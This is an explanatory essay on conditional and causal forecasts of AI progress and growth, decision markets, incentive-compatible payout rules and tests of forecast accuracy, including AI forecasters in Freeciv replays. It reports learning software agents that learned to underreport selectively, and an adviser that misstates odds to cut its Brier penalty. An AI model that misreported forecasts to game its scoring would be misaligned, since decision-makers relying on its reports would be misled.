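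Expectations of growth can also affect AI, even if the condition closes before the growth period starts, because companies build data centers in 2027 for the customers they expect in 2029. If a tax cut has already passed, for example, they have good reason to expect strong growth, and AI stays on trend partly because of that expectation. Dynomight gives a similar warning about bets on a company's share price two years after it fires its chief executive. The delay rules out a falling share price as the cause of the firing, but a spiteful new owner might fire the executive and then ruin the company. In Ruth's case, the common cause is whatever investors knew in 2027. She could adjust for a tax cut, but much of what investors know is private, and nobody could write resolution rules for it.

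Finally, if AI stays on trend, that is evidence against events that would probably have ended the trend, such as a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips or a law that strictly limited training. Ignoring the boom, suppose Ruth gives such a war a 10% chance, is sure it would take AI off trend, and thinks high growth would then have only a 2% chance. The war makes up a fifth of her off-trend futures. Without it, the chance of high growth off trend would be (0.08 − 0.002) / 0.40, or 19.5%, so 3.5 of the 28 points come from the absence of war.

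The adjustment formula doesn't work here because it requires the probability of high growth if AI stays on trend during the war, and Ruth believes AI would never stay on trend during the war. The conditional probability would be zero divided by zero. She can still imagine a war in which AI keeps improving, but by her beliefs, a bet conditional on that would always be called off.

The difference between a conditional forecast and a causal claim is clearest when the condition is unlikely, because something unusual has to happen before it can come true. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, published by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages, depending on whether the US passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced models. The model answered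 62% with the law and about 8% without. It gave the law a 1.5% chance and reasoned that only a severe shock, probably involving damage from AI, could persuade this Congress and president to pass it in time. It did not think that a pause would cause disasters. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and attributes the problem to the question.

Surveys have the same problem as markets. In the abstract of their economic survey, Karger and colleagues describe about 10 million lost jobs as "attributable to AI", although they also urge caution about the gap between scenarios. That caution is right, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too.

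### Keeping AI on trend is not a single intervention

In giving 35%, Ruth assumes that "someone keeps AI on trend" describes one action. The objection is that people could keep AI on trend in several ways, which would affect growth differently, apart from their effect on AI. A cause has a single effect on an outcome only if the way someone brings it about makes no further difference to that outcome. If both points are right, P(Y|do X) has no definite value until the forecaster says how X comes about.

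The argument comes from a dispute in medicine, in which the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman objected to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes, because the effect of losing weight depends on how people lose it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation among the ways to lose weight.

For AI, the second premise is hard to deny. The time horizon could keep doubling because companies buy more chips, because researchers find better algorithms, or because governments relax rules on power plants, data or the release of models. The third premise is also plausible. In this table the percentages are invented, and each row supposes that one method alone keeps AI on trend:

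| Method | Other effects on growth in 2029 and 2030 | Chance of high growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Few | 35% |
| Subsidized data centers, all finished by the end of 2028 | GDP loses the construction work that had raised it in 2028 | 30% |
| Looser rules on AI | Firms can also put AI to use sooner | 42% |

Pearl rejects the first premise. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet people sensibly talk about the effect of tire pressure on a bumpy ride. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs. That effect is a stable fact of biology, and it helps them judge every policy that might reduce smoking, including untried ones. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that under Hernán and Taubman's rule, epidemiologists could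 no longer call high cholesterol or an inherited mutation a cause of disease. Pearl's later paper, *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), also proposes using such an effect as a theoretical limit on what future interventions could achieve.

Pearl's reply is convincing for tires and lungs, but less so for the pace of AI. A car's ride depends on the tire pressure itself, but firms respond to what AI systems can do, what they cost and whether anyone will sell them, not to a doubling time. A month-long time horizon achieved with enormous amounts of computing might cost more per task than an employee, while the same horizon achieved with better algorithms might be cheap enough for any small business. Ruth's condition covers both cases. Pearl concedes a similar problem with obesity, for which body mass index is only a coarse proxy and a proper description would list many factors. A forecaster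 who wants P(Y|do X) to have one value would have to describe the AI of 2028 so fully that its origins no longer mattered. The scenarios in the economists' survey come closer to this than a doubling time does, because in them an ability counts only if it costs no more than a professional's work.

One way to test whether the method matters is to compare the results of different methods. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an earlier proposal to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all the treatments improved health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself would probably be the cause. Nobody can run this trial on AI, but a panel can forecast growth separately for each method. If its forecasts were 34%, 35% and 36%, a single figure would be enough. If they were 30%, 35% and 42%, the answer should be a range. Pearl also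 says to expect a range from a partly specified action such as "paint the wall red or blue".

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued against Pearl that people who evaluate a policy want to know what would happen if the government actually adopted it, including the side effects. Their question is about a specific policy, such as a subsidy or a new rule, and exponential progress is only one of its possible effects.

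### When a planner wants the conditional

Someone who only has to prepare for the future could object that the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal claim doesn't matter to them. A treasury that can't affect the pace of AI, for example, wants to know how the economy will look if AI stays on trend, whatever the reason. The documentation for FutureSearch's *Decision*, a tool for forecasting the results of choices, similarly recommends a conditional forecast when the "if" is something you observe and a causal one when it is something you choose.

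The objection is right, and using the causal figure of 35% would be a mistake for this treasury because it would leave it underprepared for high growth. If AI stays on trend, there is probably a boom as well, and a budget for that scenario should allow for it. If the treasury learned only that AI had stayed on trend, the correct figure would be 44%.

But by 2029 the treasury will usually also know whether there was a boom, and it should then plan on either 50% or 20%. The 44% suits a plan that must be set today and takes effect automatically if AI stays on trend, such as a spending rule written into law.

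The 44% is also right only if AI stays on trend for the reasons Ruth had in mind. If the government later decided to guarantee the trend with subsidies, whether or not there was a boom, AI would stay on trend in every future, and only half of those futures would have a boom. The right figure would then fall to 35%, even for a planner who had no part in the decision.

The difference can decide whether the subsidy is worthwhile for the government. Someone who compares Ruth's overall 30% with her conditional 44% would expect the guarantee to add 14 points, and someone who looks at the gap between her two branches might expect 28. The guarantee actually adds 5 points, raising 30% to 35%, because AI staying on trend adds only 10 points and would have happened half the time anyway.

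### Adjusting for common causes

The obvious remedy is to trade or forecast separately for each state of the common cause, as in Ruth's four-row table, and then apply the formula. Anders_H doubted that markets could do this. Traders may disagree about what the common causes are, and if expert opinion changes while the contracts are open, the exchange has to start again. The number of markets also doubles with each added yes-or-no cause. Ten causes have 1,024 combinations, with an average probability of about 0.1%, so nearly every called-off bet would end in a refund. One commenter replied that the number need not grow so fast if each cause directly affects only a few others, but conceded that it was unclear how to get the right quantities from a market.

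Dynomight dislikes the method for a different reason. It requires adjusting for everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, but for nothing that the condition influences. Suppose that AI raises growth only by prompting firms to reorganize. The pace of AI would then make no difference to growth among futures where firms reorganize, or among futures where they don't. A forecaster who adjusted for reorganization would therefore remove the effect they wanted to measure.

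The common cause also has to be recorded correctly. Suppose the judges who decide whether there was a boom are wrong one time in ten, in either direction. The adjustment formula then gives 39% and 21% when applied to their rulings. The gap is 18 points instead of 10, so almost half of the distortion remains, even with an error rate that would seem respectable in most markets.

Dynomight prefers setting the condition at random, which nobody can do with the pace of AI, but also describes a substitute suggested by Hanson. A market on how a president affects the risk of war would count only if the election were almost tied, so that the winner was nearly a matter of luck. This suits elections because a handful of votes can change who is president. The AI equivalent would compare futures in which the doubling time was just under seven months with those in which it was just over. The common causes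 would be almost the same in both groups, but so would the AI, because a difference of a few days in the doubling time is too small for an economy to respond to.

### Asking for the effect itself

Researchers can also ask forecasters the causal question directly. Karger and colleagues did so for six policies, asking for each policy's effect in isolation and telling participants to set aside the political or other conditions under which the country might adopt it.

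Their results for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month show why this instruction matters. The median economist expected it to have no effect on GDP growth and to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. Some participants thought rapid AI progress would make such a payment inevitable. If the US adopted it only in those futures, growth conditional on adoption would be about 3.3% a year, the economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid progress. The payments would account for none of the difference between that figure and the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%.

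One of the six policies would act directly on the pace of AI by spending 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure, funded by a small sales tax. The economists' median estimate was that it would add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. Their forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by 1.3 points over much the same period. These figures are compatible, since the program might speed AI up only slightly and the tax has costs of its own. A minister who took the 1.3 points as the benefit of the program would expect more than four times the growth the economists estimated.

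Nobody can score most answers to direct questions, because the country either adopts a policy or doesn't. Randomized trials are an exception, since the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened without the treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized. She then compared the models' forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

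This is good evidence that AI can forecast causal effects when someone has defined the treatment precisely. Detail seems to help, since Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans. The same evidence is much weaker for forecasts about the pace of AI. A trial treats some people and leaves others in the same economy untreated, whereas faster AI progress would affect a whole country at once. "Exponential progress" is also far vaguer than anything in a registered plan.

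FutureSearch asks its AI forecaster to imagine advising a person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company says this works when one person decides, supplies the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the choice, as with a grant. But no single person decides the pace of AI, the condition takes two years to resolve, and governments can reverse policies along the way. FutureSearch says it did not fix its own example about the pause. Even for grants, it found several legitimate causal questions, depending for example on whether later donations from other funders count. A forecaster who asks what exponential progress would do to growth must likewise choose whether to count the effects of laws that governments would pass in response.

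### Building a causal forecast from many conditionals

AI forecasters may make the adjustment formula practical. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. With ten yes-or-no variables, the forecaster estimates how likely each of the 1,024 combinations is, and the chance of high growth under each, once with AI on trend and once with AI off it. The formula then combines these 3,072 numbers into two causal forecasts, one for AI on trend and one for AI off it. Few people would answer that many questions, but asking an AI all of them only costs more money. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. The institute has, however, begun testing causal forecasts in a computer game that researchers can replay.

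Alexander writes that if enough relevant variables are in the forecast and the outcome still differs when only the condition changes, the result is causal. That is true only if the variables include every important common cause and nothing the condition affects. Going from ten variables to twenty makes the list more likely to cover the common causes, but also more likely to include something the condition affects. Adding branches doesn't cancel an error that all the on-trend branches share. A forecaster that overrates growth by five points in every on-trend branch will overrate the effect of AI by five points.

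A forecaster can check the numbers by weighting the branches by how common each combination is among on-trend futures. The result should match the forecaster's ordinary conditional, which for Ruth is 44%. A mismatch shows that some of the numbers are wrong, but a match doesn't show that the list of variables is complete, since all three accounts of Ruth's table would pass. Adding the variables one at a time and publishing the gap after each is more informative. If adding the boom cuts the gap from 28 points to 10 and the next nine variables barely change it, Ruth has some reason to rely on the 10, though an eleventh variable could still change it.

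## When the forecast influences the decision

Forecasts are harder to interpret when someone may act on them. Suppose a government wants unemployment below 5% in 2030. At the end of 2027 it will either slow AI development, by requiring strict licenses for large training runs, or leave it alone. It opens two called-off markets on whether unemployment will meet the target, one for each choice, and promises to take the option with the higher price. These two markets form a decision market, a set of conditional markets whose prices determine what someone does.

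### Putting the market in charge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later futarchy, a form of government based on them. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains that citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that betting markets predicted would raise it. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes two narrower uses that Hanson suggested. An aid organization could use decision markets to choose which projects to fund, and traders could bet on what large companies' share prices would be if their chief executives left or stayed.

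The obvious worry is a hidden common cause, like the investment boom that explained most of the gap between Ruth's two forecasts. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, listed "decision selection bias" as a problem. The later essay *Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information missing from the prices. If ministers act on a private briefing, their choice reveals something about the briefing. If they follow the price alone, a boom can influence their choice only by moving the price, which every trader can see.

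### Dynomight's coins

Dynomight, who in 2022 had compared conditional markets to observational studies, argued in 2025 that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Bets on an option are called off unless that option wins, and it wins only if its final price is high enough. Other traders may know things that a given trader doesn't, so a high final price is evidence that the option is good. Each trader should therefore bid what the option is worth in the cases where it wins, which is more than it is worth on average.

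Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Suppose a scanner measures the coin first, and the seller refunds the bet unless heads is more likely than tails. The bet counts only if the chance is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents. In Dynomight's argument, the other traders act as an imperfect scanner.

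The ranking of options can also go wrong. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If the truth about B comes out before the market closes, a bet on B either wins or gets its money back, so traders should pay almost $1 for it. If they think the organizer might flip the wrong coin with probability α, the fair price is

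0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α],

which is still 93 cents when α is 10%.

Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, with the truth about B due 24 hours before the close, and B's price rose to about 90%. The prices were right by the close, so only someone who acted on the earlier ones would have made a mistake. Dynomight then described a version in which the price can still be wrong at the close. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1 and reveals the truth about B on a 2. Half the time the market closes before the truth comes out, and the organizer flips B without knowing which kind of coin it is. Otherwise, the organizer flips B only if it always lands heads. Bets on B therefore count with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.795 and win with probability 0.59, so the fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents.

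If this market closes first, it picks B even though A is better. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same calculation B would trade above A even if B's chance of heads were 43%.

### A theorem about payouts

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't make traders bid their true beliefs. The proof allows the payout to depend in any way on the amount a trader pays, the final price and the outcome, except that traders get their money back whenever the final price is below some threshold.

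Suppose two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and agree on everything that follows if it does, including a 60% chance of low unemployment. They disagree about what the same policy would do if the price falls short. One puts the chance of low unemployment at 50% in that case and the other at 10%, so their overall estimates are 55% and 35%. Both get a refund if the price falls short, whatever f is, so they expect the same return from every bet. They will therefore bid the same amount, and no one can tell from their bids which estimate each trader holds.

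A reader noticed that the original proof needed a stronger assumption, which Dynomight added. The theorem now holds, but applies only to markets that refund every bet when the price is too low. It also doesn't show that the market will choose the wrong option.

### What the replies establish

Several commenters answered that a government only needs to rank its options correctly, even if the prices are wrong. Selection would preserve the ranking if it raised every price equally, but in the coin market A stays at 60 cents while B rises, because traders expect to learn more about B. If the effects of leaving AI alone are less certain than the effects of slowing it, this bias favors leaving it alone.

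Another reply is that a trader whose own bid makes an option win can't treat the high price as news from someone better informed, so pushing a bad option into first place should lose money. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows they are the last to bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second. The reply also fails in the 30-number game, where a trader who pushes B past A can still hope that the truth comes out before the market closes.

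Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices and that acting on them would be a mistake. Hanson attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. The remedies are to allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and to announce the decision time just beforehand. If the right time to decide is unknown, the organizer can open a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. Coin B would then trade at its true 59 cents, because no new information could arrive between the pricing and the flip. If the truth is sure to emerge eventually, waiting is worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 84 cents, so the market would correctly favor waiting.

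Manifold's newsletter calls the coin example artificial because traders know the exact odds and when the truth will come out. It also describes a test in which a market chose Manifold's moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent locked in each move first and could bet early in each round, but Manifold still won 4–3. The result proves little, as the newsletter says, and a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

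Both sides therefore agree on most of the mathematics. Prices can be biased, and can even rank options wrongly, if information arrives between the price and the decision. They still dispute whether prices become causal estimates once all the information is in, if traders hold different beliefs. Dynomight says nobody has stated assumptions that guarantee this. The larger disagreement is over whether organizers can, in practice, keep new information from arriving before the decision. Hanson thinks they usually can. That is plausible for a company's board, which can announce a decision and make it the same afternoon. But a law to slow AI would take months to pass, and any new model or accident in that time would change what traders and legislators knew.

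### Are decision markets parasitic?

A critic argued in 2026 that a market creates its own common causes when its prices determine policy. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue is a waste of money, but traders may assume that it would win approval only if the economy were strong. "Growth if we build the bull" then trades above "growth if we don't", and the government builds it. A trader who prices the bull by its effect alone loses money. The critic calls this parasitic because traders profit from what they know about the economy while the public pays for the statue.

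The same reasoning would apply to AI policy. A market might approve a lavish national AI campus because its approval would suggest that the boom is continuing, and reject a useful retraining program because its adoption would suggest that mass layoffs are coming.

For example, suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and growth is 3 points higher in a strong economy. The market approves the campus 70% of the time in a strong economy and 30% of the time in a weak one. The campus itself lowers growth by 0.2 points. The growth forecast conditional on approval is then 3 × (0.70 − 0.30) − 0.2 = 1.0 point higher than the forecast conditional on rejection.

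But the critic assumes approval rates like these instead of deriving them from prices. With a one-point advantage, the campus would win every time, and approval would reveal nothing about the economy. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because if the market never rejects the campus, nobody loses money by pricing rejection as a sign of disaster. There is hardly any evidence on whether traders would settle on such beliefs.

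Some cryptocurrency projects already govern themselves with conditional markets. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways a proposal's author could make "pass" trade above "fail" without creating matching value. It concludes that such a system can't run without human reviewers.

### Profiting from the worse choice

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that a trader in a decision market can always gain by misreporting if the decision-maker simply takes the option with the best forecast. To see how, suppose that both of the government's markets use Hanson's automated market maker with b set at $100, and that one trader knows the true chances:

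| Chance of low unemployment | Slow AI | Leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Price when the trader arrives | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Price after honest trading | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Price after manipulation | 0.54 | 0.55 |

If the trader only corrects the second price, the government slows AI and refunds that bet, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the first price down to 0.54, the government leaves AI alone. The government then refunds the false bet instead, and the correction has an expected gain of $13.46. The trader profits by causing the worse decision, even with no interest in AI policy. Another trader could profit by moving the first price back, so this works only for someone who trades late.

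*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) cites this result as one reason using markets to make real decisions is hard. Simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) suggest that misreporting isn't inevitable. Most software agents that learned by trial and error under this kind of rule reported honestly, but some learned to underreport selectively, much as Othman and Sandholm expected.

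A paid adviser faces a similar temptation. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest adviser leads the decision maker to choose the first option and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. The adviser can cut the expected penalty to 0.19 by falsely giving the first option a 20% chance, so that the decision maker chooses the second, whose result is easier to predict.

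One solution is to pay the adviser a share of the government's benefit, so that both want the best option chosen. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes a proof that when reports drive the decision, a decision-maker can reliably learn only the expected value of the recommended option this way. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy lets the decision-maker learn a little more. If the decision-maker knows that any two options differ in value by more than some amount, a bonus no larger than that amount rewards an honest forecast for the chosen option without making it worthwhile to recommend a worse one. The forecast for the rejected option remains untested.

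### Choosing at random 1% of the time

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a way to give forecasters a financial incentive to be honest in both branches. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the winnings and losses on the chosen option by the chance it had. Suppose the government takes the market's favorite with probability 99% and the other option with probability 1%. It multiplies payments by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, if it takes the favorite, and by 100 if it takes the other.

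The chance and the multiplier cancel out, so correcting "leave AI alone" from 0.30 to 0.55 now has an expected gain of $13.46 whichever option the market favors. Pushing "slow AI" down from 0.60 to 0.54 has an expected loss of 73 cents and no longer brings any benefit, so the trader does best by being honest in both markets.

The rule needs both the random choice and the multiplier. In the coin market with a scheduled revelation, a 1% random choice without the multiplier leaves B's price at 99 cents, because B is still almost certain to land heads whenever the organizer flips it. With the multiplier, the rare futures in which the organizer flips the always-tails coin count 100 times as much, and the fair price is exactly 59 cents. Dynomight's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a low price no longer guarantees a refund.

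Mathematically, a payout rule can both reveal causal effects and let someone act on them, provided traders care only about their winnings. The critic who called decision markets parasitic claimed that no rule could do both, but the critic's practical warning is better founded. Suppose a government decides 1% of cases by coin toss and follows the higher price in 80% of the rest. It settles bets only in the coin-toss cases, without scaling up the payments. A company seeking a contract could then risk about 158 times the contract's value on bets that distort the prices and still break even on average. Multiplying payments by 100 reduces that to about 1.6 times, but a company with enough at stake may still find it worthwhile.

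The government loses little by choosing at random. Once in a hundred decisions it takes an option that is five points worse, so it loses an average of 0.05 points per decision. The traders' risks are a bigger problem. A trader who corrects the forecast for "leave AI alone" has a 1% chance that the bet counts, and then wins $6,061 or loses $4,418. In the version with contracts that Wang and Pfeiffer designed, the trader makes the same correction by buying about 105 contracts for $44.18, with no refund and a 0.55% chance of receiving about $10,480. The expected gain is still $13.46, but few people would want a bet that pays so rarely, and the sponsor must be able to cover the payout.

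*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a way to avoid random choice. The decision-maker keeps one piece of evidence secret and pays forecasters for predicting it. A government might use a confidential survey of firms' hiring plans. Payment doesn't depend on which policy the government adopts, so it can always choose the one that looks best. This works only if the survey is a good guide to the policy's results and the forecasters can't see or influence it.

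### What could be randomized

No one can randomize the world's rate of AI progress. Developers work in several countries, and a government that believed continued progress was dangerous would be unlikely to let a 1% random draw overrule it. The method suits smaller, repeated choices. An agency with 100 applications for grants to help firms adopt AI could open a market on each, fund five at random, settle the bets on those five and refund the rest. It could then use prices from the other markets to choose more grants, and traders could use the same stake in many markets. The agency would still have to scale up payments to deter applicants from inflating their own prices.

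For policies, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market has approved. This avoids adopting bad policies by chance, but it improves only the estimate of what happens if a proposal is rejected. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether bets should count only after a random rejection, since ordinary rejections are still subject to selection bias. That matters whenever traders are unsure whether the market will approve a proposal.

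A state could likewise choose ten of its 40 counties at random for faster data-center permits. Traders could forecast the effect on local construction and jobs without worrying about why those counties got the permits. The results would be little help in forecasting how fast the national economy would grow if AI stayed on trend, because the AI models would be available in all 40 counties.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

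Publishing a forecast can change the outcome even if nobody has promised to follow it. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 30% chance if AI stays on trend and a 2% chance if the government slows it. The government will slow AI if a respected forecast puts the overall chance above 10%, and otherwise do nothing. Any forecast above 10% then lowers the true chance to 2%, and any other forecast leaves it at 30%, so no single number can be right.

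The pair "30% on trend, 2% if slowed" is right in both cases. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example with Covid-19 cases and social distancing. They prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every route that could link the forecast to the outcome.

Conditioning on AI's pace may not remove every way a forecast can affect its own outcome. Companies might respond to a published forecast of a 30% risk by adding safeguards while AI stays on trend, which would lower the risk without changing the condition. To rule out that effect, the forecaster would have to condition on the safeguards as well.

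Hidden information can also make a conditional forecast defeat itself. Suppose secret government tests are equally likely to show a 10% or a 50% risk if AI stays on trend, for an average of 30%. The government looks at the tests only if the published conditional forecast is above 20%, and then slows AI if they show the higher risk. If the forecast is 30%, AI stays on trend only when the risk is 10%, so the forecast is too high. If the forecast is 10%, the government doesn't look and the average risk is 30%, so the forecast is too low. Publishing the test results and making a separate forecast for each possible result would solve the problem.

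A conditional forecast goes unscored if its warning makes the condition fail. Suppose the true risk is 5% if AI stays on trend, and an activist pushes a called-off market up to 30% just before it closes. If the government responds by slowing AI, the market is called off and the activist gets a full refund. If a company instead pushes a true 30% down to 5%, AI stays on trend and the bets count, so the company can expect to lose about $32 on a market maker with b set at $100. Refunds therefore make false alarms cheaper than false reassurance. They also mean that when the government heeds a warning, the market provides no evidence of whether the warning was accurate.

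## How accurate conditional forecasts have been

Conditional forecasts are hard to check even when nobody acts on them, because only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate that forecast was. If AI progress stayed on trend and growth was high, that result would be consistent with both Ruth's 44% and Lena's 70%.

### How many results it takes

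Telling a good conditional forecaster from a mediocre one takes hundreds of resolved questions. Suppose Ruth answers many questions on which the true chance is 44%. She says 44% each time, and a rival says 35%. Her Brier penalty is lower than the rival's by an average of 0.0081 per question, but luck makes the difference on any one question vary by about 0.089. She needs about 490 scored questions before her average lead is twice the typical effect of luck on that average. If half of the conditions fail, those questions can't be scored, so she has to answer nearly 1,000.

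More questions about the same scenario don't help much in measuring accuracy, because the scenario can happen only once. Ruth could also forecast wages, employment and electricity use if AI stays on trend to the end of 2028, but either all of these forecasts could be scored or none could, and one economic boom could determine how most of them turn out.

Forecasting skill also has no absolute scale, so researchers can only compare forecasters with one another. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that getting 85% of questions right means little if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Metaculus accordingly set out to name a champion in its Conditional Cup, which ran until the end of 2024. The Cup had about 60 pairs of questions, and at most one question in each pair could be scored. If the true chances were near 50%, 60 scored forecasts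 would reliably separate a perfect forecaster only from rivals who were off by about 26 percentage points every time.

### The Iowa markets of 1996

In early 1996, before Republicans had chosen their presidential candidate, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, let traders bet on how each possible nominee would do against President Bill Clinton. Berg and Rietz wrote in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (2003) that they knew of no other large set of conditional markets.

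The exchange sold two contracts for each possible nominee. One paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share. Both paid nothing if the party nominated someone else, so they worked like joint contracts. If the two contracts for Senator Bob Dole cost 38 and 42 cents respectively, their combined price of 80 cents implies an 80% chance that he becomes the nominee, because together they pay $1 if he does. Dividing 42 by 80 gives Clinton's expected share of the vote against Dole, 52.5%.

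Traders bought and sold nearly 9,000 contracts between February 4 and March 13, when Dole's last serious rival withdrew. Over that period, prices put Clinton ahead of Dole by an average of 5.18 percentage points. Clinton won in November by 9.2 points, with 54.6% of the vote rather than the 52.6% traders expected. The forecast was good for one made eight months before an election, but it is only one result.

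Prices also implied that the other Republicans would have beaten Clinton by 0.86 points on average. Berg and Rietz conclude that the party could have used the markets to pick a stronger candidate. Nobody can check this conclusion, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

The prices for the other candidates were very noisy. By early March, Dole had more than a 90% chance of the nomination, so all the other contracts together cost less than 10 cents. If both contracts in a pair cost 2 cents, the implied result is a tie, but if the Republican one rises by a fifth of a cent, the implied result is a Republican lead of almost five points. Berg and Rietz acknowledge that some of the volatility may come from dividing such small prices.

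The conditional forecasts also depended on how a candidate would have come to be nominated, so they weren't causal. A candidate who overtook Dole would have had to win primaries that traders expected them to lose, and so would have turned out more popular than traders had thought. The forecasts therefore didn't show how the same candidate would have done if party leaders had simply picked them.

### Oil, shares and the Iraq war

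Economists can also infer a conditional forecast from markets that have no conditional contracts. Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the betting exchange Tradesports sold a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) treated the contract's price as the probability of war and compared it with the price of oil.

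Their reasoning uses the law of total probability. Today's oil price is roughly

P(war) × (price if there is a war) + P(no war) × (price if there is not).

If the two prices in brackets stay the same, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of war moves today's price by a tenth of the gap between them. Oil rose by about $1 for every 10 points, so the gap was about $10. With oil at $35 and a 75% chance of war, traders expected $37.50 with a war and $27.50 without one. The same method implied that a war would lower the value of US shares by about 15%.

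The method fails if the news that makes war more likely also changes the effects people expect a war to have. For instance, a report that Iraq had chemical weapons could have raised both the chance of an invasion and the damage traders expected from one. The estimated gap would then be too large.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) revisited these estimates in *Using Markets to Inform Policy* and found that the link between war news and prices still held in data from after the original study. The immediate consequences of the war were better than traders had expected, and the industries and countries that had suffered most from news of war recovered. This confirmed which of them had been exposed, but it is weak evidence about whether 15% was too pessimistic. Option prices before the war had implied a 70% chance of a fall of up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall of 15% to 30%, and a 10% chance of a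 larger fall. When a few possible disasters pull down the average like this, the outcome will usually be better than the average, even if the forecast is exactly right.

### Replaying a simulated world

In 2017 IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded DAGGRE and SciCast, proposed a program called FOCUS to test forecasts about what would have happened under different circumstances. Forecasters would read reports of *Civilization* games played by computers, and the organizers would score their answers by running the games again, which researchers can't do with an election or a war.

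Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI forecasters in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They run a simulation to a certain point, save it, and write a report on the simulated world. An AI model reads the report and answers questions about what happens next. They then replay the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 300 of the replays, the true probability was 30%, and a forecast of 50% was off by 20 percentage points. A real-world forecast could be scored only against the single outcome that occurred.

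Replays also produce true conditional probabilities, because the researchers can count only the replays in which the condition happened. They can then measure a forecast's error against a known probability rather than a single outcome, so they don't need hundreds of questions to separate skill from luck.

They tested 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting each one allowed.

### Revealed facts in Freeciv

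Freeciv is a free version of *Civilization*, in which countries build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Lee and colleagues ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilizations, and saved them at turn 60. A model first answered a question about a turn between 120 and 210, such as whether one civilization would have a higher score than another. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and repeated the question. They did this for 400 combinations of question and fact.

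The fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points in 185 of the 400 cases. In those cases, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, so the facts did not make the forecasts more accurate on average. For example, suppose a fact raises the true chance from 30% to 44%. A model that goes from 30% to 65% moves in the right direction, but its error grows from 14 points to 21. The models did not consistently move too far or too little. They did worst when the fact and the question were about the same quantity, such as the number of cities a civilization had.

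No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact. The table gives the average squared error once the fact was known, and its square root, which is a typical error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 models, on average | 0.119 | 34 points |
| How often similar events happened in the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
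| The true probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

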